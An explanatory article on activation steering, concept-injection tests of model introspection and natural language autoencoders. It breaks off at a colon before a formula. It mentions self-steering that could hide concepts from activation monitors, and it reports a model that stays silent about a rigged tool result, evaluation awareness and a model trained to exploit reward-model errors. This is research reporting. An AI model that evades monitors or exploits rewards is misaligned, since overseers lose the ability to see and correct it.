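# Language models that steer their own activations, and what could go wrong

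## How a model's activations can be read and changed

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To produce each word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Over the past few years, researchers have learned to translate some of these numbers into readable concepts, and to change a model's behaviour by altering them while it runs. They call this alteration *steering*, and it leaves the model's weights, the values set by training, unchanged. In *self-steering*, the model itself chooses the alteration, either through a tool it has been given or through its own internal processing. A model that did this well might reduce its own overconfidence. It might also hide a concept from software that monitors activations for signs of unsafe behaviour, or strengthen a concept that nobody wanted.

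### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of transformer blocks. Every block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last block, another matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program running the model draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

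Layers do not overwrite this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a *residual stream*: each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output back in. At any depth, then,

stream = original embedding + the outputs of all layers so far.

A layer's output stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they read. The additive design also makes steering easy, because an experimenter can add a vector to the sum as if it were another layer's output, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

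The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in a small model and can be tens of thousands wide in a large one. A single number need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from or write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful *directions*. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe this geometrically. A perpendicular dropped from the activation onto a concept's direction lands at a point that shows how prominent the concept is at that stage of processing. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the reading is the dot product h·v, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

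To let attention use earlier tokens, the model computes three further vectors per token at each layer: a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the query as encoding what information is wanted at a token, the key as encoding what kind of information the token can supply, and the value as holding the content. The model compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and mixes in their values in proportion to the match. The program stores old keys and values in the *key-value (KV) cache* to avoid recomputing them at every step. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers.

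An edit can keep affecting a model after the steering stops, because the model caches keys and values from earlier tokens. Suppose an experimenter steers tokens 20 to 30 and then stops. The experimenter adds no vector at token 50, but the cached keys and values from tokens 20 to 30 still reflect the edit at every layer above it, and token 50 can attend to them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used this effect in a 2026 experiment. Its researchers asked a model about steering that had already ended, once with the steered cache in place and once with the steering cleared from it. The visible conversation was the same both times, so any difference in the answers had to come through the cache.

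### Making a steering vector and applying it

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. When they added the difference while the model continued "I hate you because", it wrote a declaration of love instead of an insult. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL, steered the text to that topic more than 90% of the time, against a baseline of about 2%.

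One pair of prompts differs in many accidental ways, and the subtraction keeps all of them. The usual remedy is to average. As *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) sets it out, the recipe takes one set of texts that show a concept and another that do not:

v = (mean activation over texts with the concept) − (mean activation over texts without it).

Anything the two sets share appears in both means and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) matched the sets very closely, using hundreds of multiple-choice questions in which the two versions differed only in the final answer letter. Llama 2 endorsed a user's plan to eat dessert at every meal when they added their sycophancy vector, and advised against the plan when they subtracted it. UK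 AISI used less closely matched text. It had about 150 contrasting stories per concept, one group with a narrator in the relevant state (anxious or focused, for example) and the other with a neutral narrator. The team skipped the first fifty tokens of each story, subtracted the means and rescaled every vector to a length of 4.0, so that steering strengths would be roughly comparable across vectors. This kind of averaging is still a standard choice, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as simple and well supported.

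To apply the vector, the experimenter picks a layer and some token positions and replaces the activation h there with

h' = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept. Two dimensions are enough to see what happens. Let h = (1.0, 2.0), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 4. Then

h' = (1.0 + 4 × 0.6, 2.0 + 4 × 0.8) = (3.4, 5.2).

Before the edit, the reading along v was 1.0 × 0.6 + 2.0 × 0.8 = 2.2. Afterwards it is 3.4 × 0.6 + 5.2 × 0.8 = 6.2. The reading rises by exactly α because v has length 1. The reading along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) stays at −0.4. But the edit also unintentionally changes the reading of a concept whose direction partly overlaps with v. For example, the reading along (1, 0) rises from 1.0 to 3.4. In general, the reading along any other direction u shifts by α(u·v), so a vector that overlaps with an unwanted concept strengthens that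 concept too.

All of this holds only at the edited layer. The layers above process h' in ways that no simple formula captures, so only experiments can show whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text worse, so they kept to a moderate range. Moderate steering can still have a large effect. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, contrasted a reasoning model's quick, correct solutions to mathematics problems with all its other attempts. Adding the resulting direction while the model continued from the beginnings of those other attempts raised the share of correct continuations from 26.6% to 66.0%. The second figure probably overstates the method's effect somewhat, since the team chose the layer and the strength by their results on the same pool of problems.

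The choice of source text has a surprisingly large effect on steering. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only the activations used to build the vector. Steering succeeded about 20% of the time with activations averaged over answers that displayed the target behaviour, and about 48% of the time with activations from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, before any answer existed. Their explanation is that the model's state when it is about to do something is more useful for steering than its state after it has done it.

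An effective steering vector also doesn't have to resemble anything the model does unaided. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with the natural change in activation when a model switches from one task to another. In their two test cases, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times the size of the typical natural change, and vectors reduced to natural size had very little effect. Two cases are not many, but the result is a reason for caution about experiments that plant a concept by steering and then test how the model responds to it, because the planted state may be far outside the model's ordinary range.

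### Probes and sparse autoencoder features

Reading an activation takes a *decoder*, which is any method that turns the vector into a score, a label or (with newer methods) a whole sentence. The simplest is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) used the common form, logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and converts it to a probability: p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). The weights w define a direction learned from the labels, so a probe is another dot product. The paper's probes for sentiment, ethics and truth reached 73.1% accuracy on average, which is useful but leaves many errors. A probe that developers use for oversight, to flag activations associated with unsafe content or intent, is called an *activation monitor*. A good probe does not automatically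 supply a good steering vector. Ye and colleagues point out that a property can be readable from activations without giving researchers a way to change the model's behavior, and the probe may have found a trace of the property that later layers don't use.

A probe tests for one concept, which somebody has to choose beforehand, while a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) produces a long list of possible concepts. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each entry of an activation takes part in many concepts. An SAE is a separate network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder expands the activation into a much longer list, under a training penalty that keeps most entries at zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original activation from the few that remain. Each entry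 in the long list is a *feature*. To label it, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. If a feature responds to cats, for example, researchers might steer the model towards cats by turning that feature up, rebuilding the activation and putting it back into the model. This can go wrong because the rebuilt activation is only an approximation and the label is a guess from examples.

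### The self-steering loop

If a model answered a medical question with too much certainty and then steered its own activations to correct this, the full process would have five steps.

1. Software reads the activations at some layer while the model answers.
2. A decoder translates them, perhaps into a confidence score or a list of active features.
3. The model chooses a change, such as lowering the reading for certainty, and how large it should be.
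4. The change takes effect in the residual stream.
5. A fresh reading, together with the new answer, shows whether the change did what the model intended and whether anything else moved.

Experimenters have let models change their own activations in three ways. One is to give the model a tool. UK AISI gave two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, a set of 40 steering vectors. The model writes a call naming a vector and a strength, and ordinary software adds the vector to the model's activations. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), a model could also call a reset function that removed steering the researchers had imposed on it. A model using a tool needs skill only in choosing the steering, not in manipulating its activations directly, and the tool calls leave a record of every choice.

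Another way to change a model's activations is to ask the model to do it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic told models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, and measured how strongly the word showed up in the activations. Lindsey added no vector, so any change had to come from how the model processed the instruction.

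The remaining option is to show the model a score and ask it to raise it, without explaining what the score measures. Aoki and colleagues borrowed this method from neurofeedback, in which people watch, for example, a circle that changes size with their brain activity and learn by trial and error to enlarge it.

Most experiments cover only part of the loop. The Qwen models chose their own vectors but received no decoded reading of the vectors' effects on them. Lindsey chose the word and took the measurements without showing the models the results. The design of Aoki and colleagues comes closest to the full loop, since software reads the activations, decodes them and reports back on every turn, but the model receives only a number and cannot look up which concept it is supposed to be changing.

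### Privileged access

A model that succeeds in reporting or changing its own state might do so only by reading its own text. Ruling this out would require showing that the model has *privileged access*, which is information about its own state that an observer of its inputs and outputs could not recover. Aoki and colleagues compare it to hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

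The standard example of how a test can mislead concerns sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each next token is drawn. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models whether their temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a minimal form of introspection if the model reached it by considering its own output, because the temperature had then affected the report through the text. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, thought this far too generous, because it would also credit a patient with introspection for reading a thermometer. They had four models write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2 and then judge the setting. The reports followed the style of the text. The models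 nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real value. They also judged their own sentences no better than other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence.

Temperature is a hard case, though, so this failure may not generalize. The setting changes the final probabilities after the last layer, so no activation contains it directly. A model could still have an advantage in inferring it in principle, since its own processing reflects which words it had rated likely, and a run of unlikely words would stand out. Song and colleagues found no sign that models use this. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. In one study, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it. In another, models'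 judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

Researchers also disagree about who the outside observer is. Aoki and colleagues mean someone who sees only the text. Song and colleagues ask whether a third party could get the information as reliably with the same amount of compute or less, so a state that a probe can read with little compute might pass the text-only test but fail theirs. Even the text-only test rules out many ways a model could appear to steer itself. A model that has to raise a sentiment score can write something cheerful, and its activations will change with the words. Aoki and colleagues prevent this by requiring the model to output the same sentence on every turn.

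## Whether models notice concepts planted in their activations

To steer itself without a decoder, a model must first read its own state. This ability is hard to test because if a model reports that it is thinking about bread, an observer usually has no easy way to check. Asking models to predict their own behaviour doesn't settle the matter. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) points out that a model might do that from learned abstractions, without consulting any particular internal state. In concept injection, the experimenter knows the right answer in advance, having added a chosen concept's steering vector to the residual stream, and asks the model whether it detects anything. The concept appears nowhere in the prompt, so a model that reports it before writing anything related must have drawn on its activations.

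### Lindsey's experiments

Jack Lindsey introduced this test in October 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models. The procedure had four steps.

1. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words. For "bread", the model read "Tell me about bread", and Lindsey took the activation just before the answer and subtracted the average activation for other words.
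2. A prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.
3. On injection trials, Lindsey added one of the vectors at a single layer, from the line break before the question to the end of the answer. On control trials, Lindsey added nothing.
4. A second language model graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to report an injected thought and name the right concept, and the report could not come after the name.

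The rule about order matters because a steered model tends to talk about the concept whether or not it notices the steering. If it wrote about bread for two sentences and then remarked on its odd interest in bread, it could have inferred that interest from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. No production model reported an injection in 100 control trials. Opus 4.1 succeeded most often with injections about two thirds of the way through the model, at strengths of 2 and 4. Injections in later layers sometimes made it mention the concept without recognising an injection, and much stronger injections made its answers incoherent.

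Detection also depended on the kind of vector. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It reported random directions in only 9 of 100 trials, even when Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8. It detected reversed concept vectors about as well as ordinary ones, but the words it claimed to notice followed no pattern. This was an early hint that a model might detect an injection without identifying the concept.

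Lindsey tested two more mundane explanations. Injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no rise in "yes" answers. The model might also claim a detection as an excuse to mention the concept. To remove that incentive, Lindsey invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials. Explaining the set-up made a difference. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers looked like introspection.

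In another experiment, Lindsey injected the vector for an unrelated word while the model read a sentence. All the models performed well above chance at both repeating the sentence and naming the word, so the injection did not overwrite what they were reading. In a further experiment, Lindsey prefilled the model's response with a random word and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected that word's vector before the prefill, Claude accepted the word as its own more often, sometimes with an invented reason. Injecting the vector after the prefill had no similar effect, so the model seems to check the word against what it had been about to say. This effect was strongest at a layer only slightly over halfway through the model, which suggests a different mechanism from the one behind detection.

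Lindsey interpreted these results cautiously. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* says that failure is the normal outcome and warns that models may embellish their reports with unverifiable details. For example, Opus 4.1 called one injected concept "overly intense", but the experiment doesn't show whether that description had any basis in its activations.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

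A model's activations may hold more evidence of an injection than its answers show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a stricter design. They steered the model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation whose text they had fixed beforehand. They then removed the vector, kept the KV cache and asked the model about the injection. As in the UK AISI experiment, only the cache could carry a trace of the steering.

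The team measured the probability of "yes" as the next token instead of counting answers. With a plain question, injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change no ordinary test would detect. They then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how earlier activations reach later tokens through the cache. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% without one. Averaging the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" gives (39.9 + 99.2)/2, or about 69.6%, where chance is 50%.

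Other prompts make it doubtful that the model understood the explanation and looked in the right place. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" reached 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as fine-tuning did about as well as the accurate one. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document that had helped the first model lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The team had already written in *Latent introspection and other open source introspection* that the helpful information need not be true. The jump from 0.3% to 39.9% therefore shows that prompting can strongly affect detection in one model, but does not establish that accurate self-knowledge caused the improvement.

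Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also traced the signal through the model's layers with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

One possible cause is that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, teaches models to deny having thoughts at all. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, tested this idea on Gemma3-27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Earlier research had found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a model refuses a request. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from the model's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false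 positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injections that the model both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, so in more than half of the extra detections the model did not name the concept correctly.

A trained *bias vector*, a constant vector added to one layer's output on every trial, produced an even larger gain. After training on 400 concepts, it raised detection on 100 others by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7, with no false positives. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it contains no information about whether a concept was injected or which one. The rest of the network must already have been computing this, and the vector mainly made the model more likely to report it.

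Fine-tuning can also teach models to detect steering. In a 2026 study described by Macar and colleagues, Fonseca Rivera and Africa's fine-tuned models reached up to 95.5% accuracy and correctly named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training, with no false positives. The training also weakened the models' refusals, which fits the apparent tension between refusing and reporting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) excludes such results because fine-tuning may install a mechanism for this one task. That is reasonable when studying what models do naturally, but the objection matters less for self-steering, where a trained skill could be just as useful if it also worked on states that nobody had planted.

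### What else could produce a correct report

Singh and colleagues require a test for introspection to show both privileged access and *second-order computation*, which means that the report must come from a representation of another internal state. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. This program could be reliable, and an observer who saw only the text could not match it, but nothing in it represents an activation as an activation.

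Some well-known tests do not establish even privileged access. In these tests, researchers compute a label from a model's activations while it reads a sentence, show the model labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on the input embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, and these matched or outperformed the models. When the team built labels from an arbitrary direction that did not track the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label. The models could therefore have succeeded on the original labels by working out what sentences with the same label had in common.

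Concept injection avoids this flaw because the text contains no trace of the vector. But in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they insisted in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought on 48.5% of gaslight trials but only 10.9% of real injections. It never reported one on trials with neither a gaslighting prompt nor an injection.

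The team also gave models three answers to choose from: an injected thought, a manipulated prompt or nothing. With one of the two prompts the team tried, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows. The few remaining answers in the second row were unusable.

| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injected thought" | Model answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
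| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model clearly responded to the injections, since it answered "nothing" much less often, but it was poor at identifying the kind of interference. When it reported any interference, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt. This shows at most a weak ability to tell the two apart, and the results varied widely between concepts. With the other prompt, the model performed near chance.

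In the main runs, the settings that gave the best detection were at layers 2 to 8, while Lindsey's best layer was two thirds of the way through the model. Singh and colleagues also searched much later layers, and none gave a more accurate result. This search matters because adding a concept so early could explain the confusion. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, and a concept added at layer 2 may affect the rest of the network much as a different word in the prompt would.

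Another worry is that injection shifts yes-or-no answers in general. *Introspection or entropy*, which covers 14 open models, traces the shifts to how confident the model was in "yes" or "no" before the injection. It compares log-odds instead of counting answers, because counts can hide a shift. Suppose injection adds 5 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. If a model starts at −5 on the injection question, its probability of "yes" rises from 0.7% to 50%. On an obvious factual question, it might start at −12, and the probability would rise from 0.0006% to only 0.09%. A count of answers would probably show only the first change, so a control that counts answers to obvious questions could miss a general bias.

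Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used questions much closer to the original. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%, with no false positives in a small set of control trials. They then asked Qwen whether a concept had been injected into a different model, and at many layers it answered yes just as often. At one setting, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It also agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A good part of the raw detection rate therefore appears to come from a bias towards "yes" on questions of this form. But in the layers they went on to study, the rates were higher for the question about Qwen's own injection, so Lederman and Mahowald concluded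 that the bias did not explain all of the detection.

### Detecting that, without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald's main claim is that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that a model detects that something is wrong and then guesses what it was. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses also tended towards concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "violin" for "trumpet".

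They then showed that detection and naming can change separately. Replacing the model's opening "Ok" with the injected word, a visible hint, raised correct naming more than detection in both models. When they instead stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed, but mentions of the right concept fell sharply at later injection layers. Wrong guesses also appeared early, about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took until about word 43 when the injection was at layer 35. This is what one would expect if the model detected an anomaly early and ongoing steering later pulled its text towards the concept.

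This may explain some failed replications. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* searched across layers and strengths and found no case that met Lindsey's full criterion, which requires naming the concept correctly. Lederman and Mahowald found some correct names with the same model, 12.9% at the best layer, so differences in procedure or grading must also matter.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence on the other side. They gave Qwen-32B a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled on each trial, and measured the probability it gave each digit. The model picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never picked "cats" or "bread". With their best prompt, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. A tendency to say the concept's name would not produce the right digit. Lederman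 and Mahowald reply that the injected concept may persist in the cache and affect the choice without the model recognising that it was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and their own data support it. The information about the concept was highest with a prompt under which the model detected injections no better than chance.

### What the defenders can answer

The defenders have a good reply to the idea that injection only pushes models towards "yes". If a single direction controlled the answer, adding a vector and subtracting it would shift the activations equally far in opposite ways along that direction, so at most one of the two could trigger a detection. Macar and colleagues steered both ways along the difference between pairs of easily detected concepts, and for 23.3% of pairs, both ways triggered detection. Lederman and Mahowald also found that injection raised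 the odds of "yes" in the middle layers for the introspection question, even when the final answer was "no", but lowered them for unrelated questions. Macar and colleagues report that the critic Victor Godet found similar shifts for both kinds of question in Mistral-22B, but later found above-chance detection in a task with no yes-or-no answer.

Macar and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. In Gemma3-27B, some later features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Features just above the injection layer respond to various injected vectors and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The base model, before post-training, shows this pattern only weakly and reports an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there is one. In the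 OLMo-3.1-32B family, models first distinguished injection from no injection after a training stage that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones.

None of this refutes Singh and colleagues, because the circuit looks like an anomaly detector, which is what they suspected. Lindsey had also suggested one. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers imply. Singh and colleagues don't claim to have shown that models lack introspection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say outright that they have not shown second-order monitoring. The remaining dispute is largely about whether detecting unusual internal activity counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues suggest some evidence that would help, such as whether later processing uses the signal to hedge an answer or to control something. That evidence would also be the most relevant to self-steering, where detecting unusual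 activity matters only if the model can act on it.

### A model that has to diagnose itself

To correct a fault in its own activations, a model without a decoder must detect the fault and identify which concept to turn down. The evidence that models can name a planted concept is much weaker than the evidence that they can detect one. A model that detected an unwanted vector but wrongly guessed "apple" would steer away from apples and leave the fault in place.

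A model's reports of unwanted concepts could be hard to use as an alarm. The most sensitive untrained case was the Gemma model without its refusal direction. If 100 of every 10,000 answers contained an unwanted concept, then at Macar and colleagues' rates this model would correctly report about 64 of them and raise about 723 false alarms, so only around 8% of its reports would be right. The ordinary model raised no false alarms in their tests, but it missed almost nine in ten injections at the same strength. These rates come from prompts that told the model to expect injections, so they may not hold in ordinary use.

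The faults most worth correcting may not be anomalies. Shih, Winnicki and Darve found that effective steering vectors are many times larger than the changes a model makes naturally, which gives an anomaly detector a large signal to respond to. But if a model is routinely overconfident, for example on medical questions, that state is normal for it, and there is no obvious reason why a circuit that responds to departures from normal would react.

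*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows that a model can have a state without reliably reporting it. The researchers injected a pain state that changed a model's behaviour. A decoder could read the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and the model could learn through training to name it without error. Before that training, its reports of pain hardly ever exceeded those in matched control conditions, and the one exception was an excess of 2.2 percentage points.

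## Turning activations into words that the model could read

If a model can't diagnose its own faults, software might do it instead. A probe would detect only faults that somebody had already suspected, so an open-ended description would be more useful, and a language model could read it most easily in words. Anthropic published two decoders in 2026 that turn activations into words. One writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the other produces a ranked list of single words. Researchers can also run both in reverse to turn a change of wording into a change of activation, so either could in principle supply both the reading and the edit in the self-steering loop.

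### Natural language autoencoders

The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with three copies of one language model. The first stays unchanged and provides activations from a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. The second, the *activation verbalizer*, learns to turn an activation into a description of under 500 tokens. The third, the *activation reconstructor*, learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer and the reconstructor together make up a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA).

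The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where one word's embedding would normally go. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstructor's version of it, training tries to reduce

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two. The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer has to learn by reinforcement, because its output is a string of sampled words and the error can't flow back through the sampling. It earns more reward for a description that leads to a closer reconstruction. The team reports the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. Their finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of L₀.

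This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the team first fine-tuned both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of a text snippet. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning.

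The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and decoded the activation at the line break, before the model had written anything. The description mentioned a greedy rabbit and the rhyme "habit", and the model's next line ended in "starving rabbit". The description also quoted a sentence about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

### What the descriptions added to an audit

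The team ran five tests in which they knew roughly what an activation should contain. Descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they tried, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, for example, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that had only read the original text would probably do well on these tests too, so the results don't show that an NLA finds anything hidden.

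The safety audit of Opus 4.6 before its release is better evidence. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the model replied in it, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message, which was the most obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples. The researchers also rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing the influence of features supported this.

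NLAs also detected *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is in a test. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers decoded 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being in a test. They flagged 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary conversations. The rate also moved in the expected direction when they made the tests more realistic or steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness.

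These flags are a rough measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations, so a decoded concept may reflect the topic of the conversation rather than the model's view of its own situation. The NLA also missed evaluation awareness that was present. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, its descriptions showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed, even at tokens right next to the statement. If a model read a description of its own activations that showed no problem, it could not safely conclude that there was none.

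Another language model can make some use of the descriptions. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Sonnet had no access to the training data. Anthropic reports that it found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, as NLAs trained at a later layer described some of Haiku's individual quirks but never mentioned reward models.

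### Invented details

Other descriptions contain errors like the white jacket. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of this NLA's claims about themes fitted the text, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

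A model reading a description of itself could catch many of these errors by checking the description against the original text, which it would still have. It could not check claims about its own reasoning this way, and it would need that kind of claim to steer itself.

An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a good reconstruction is not evidence that the description is true. The researchers trained two NLAs on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the NLAs' claims against the text.

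| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA trained from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, even though its descriptions were nearly all wrong. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less accurate. The researchers suggest two explanations for how false descriptions can still allow good reconstruction. The first is that the descriptions usually quote the last word of the text correctly, and that word may carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last word, supports this explanation because it scored 0.67 on reconstruction. The second is that the false claims may follow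 a pattern that the reconstructor learns to use as a code.

The researchers used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration, and their NLA is clearly less accurate than the Opus 4.6 NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also have some evidence against a hidden code in their own NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the usable information seems to be in the meaning of the words. But a description can help the reconstructor recover the activation accurately and still say something false about the model.

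### Turning an edited description into an edit

The reconstructor exists mainly to train the verbalizer, but it is also what makes an NLA interesting for self-steering, since it accepts any description, including one that somebody has changed. In the couplet example, the team rewrote the description by hand, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted:

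Δ = reconstruction(edited description) − reconstruction(original description).

Subtraction removes any reconstruction error that the two versions share. The team rescaled this difference and added it to the real activation at the line break:

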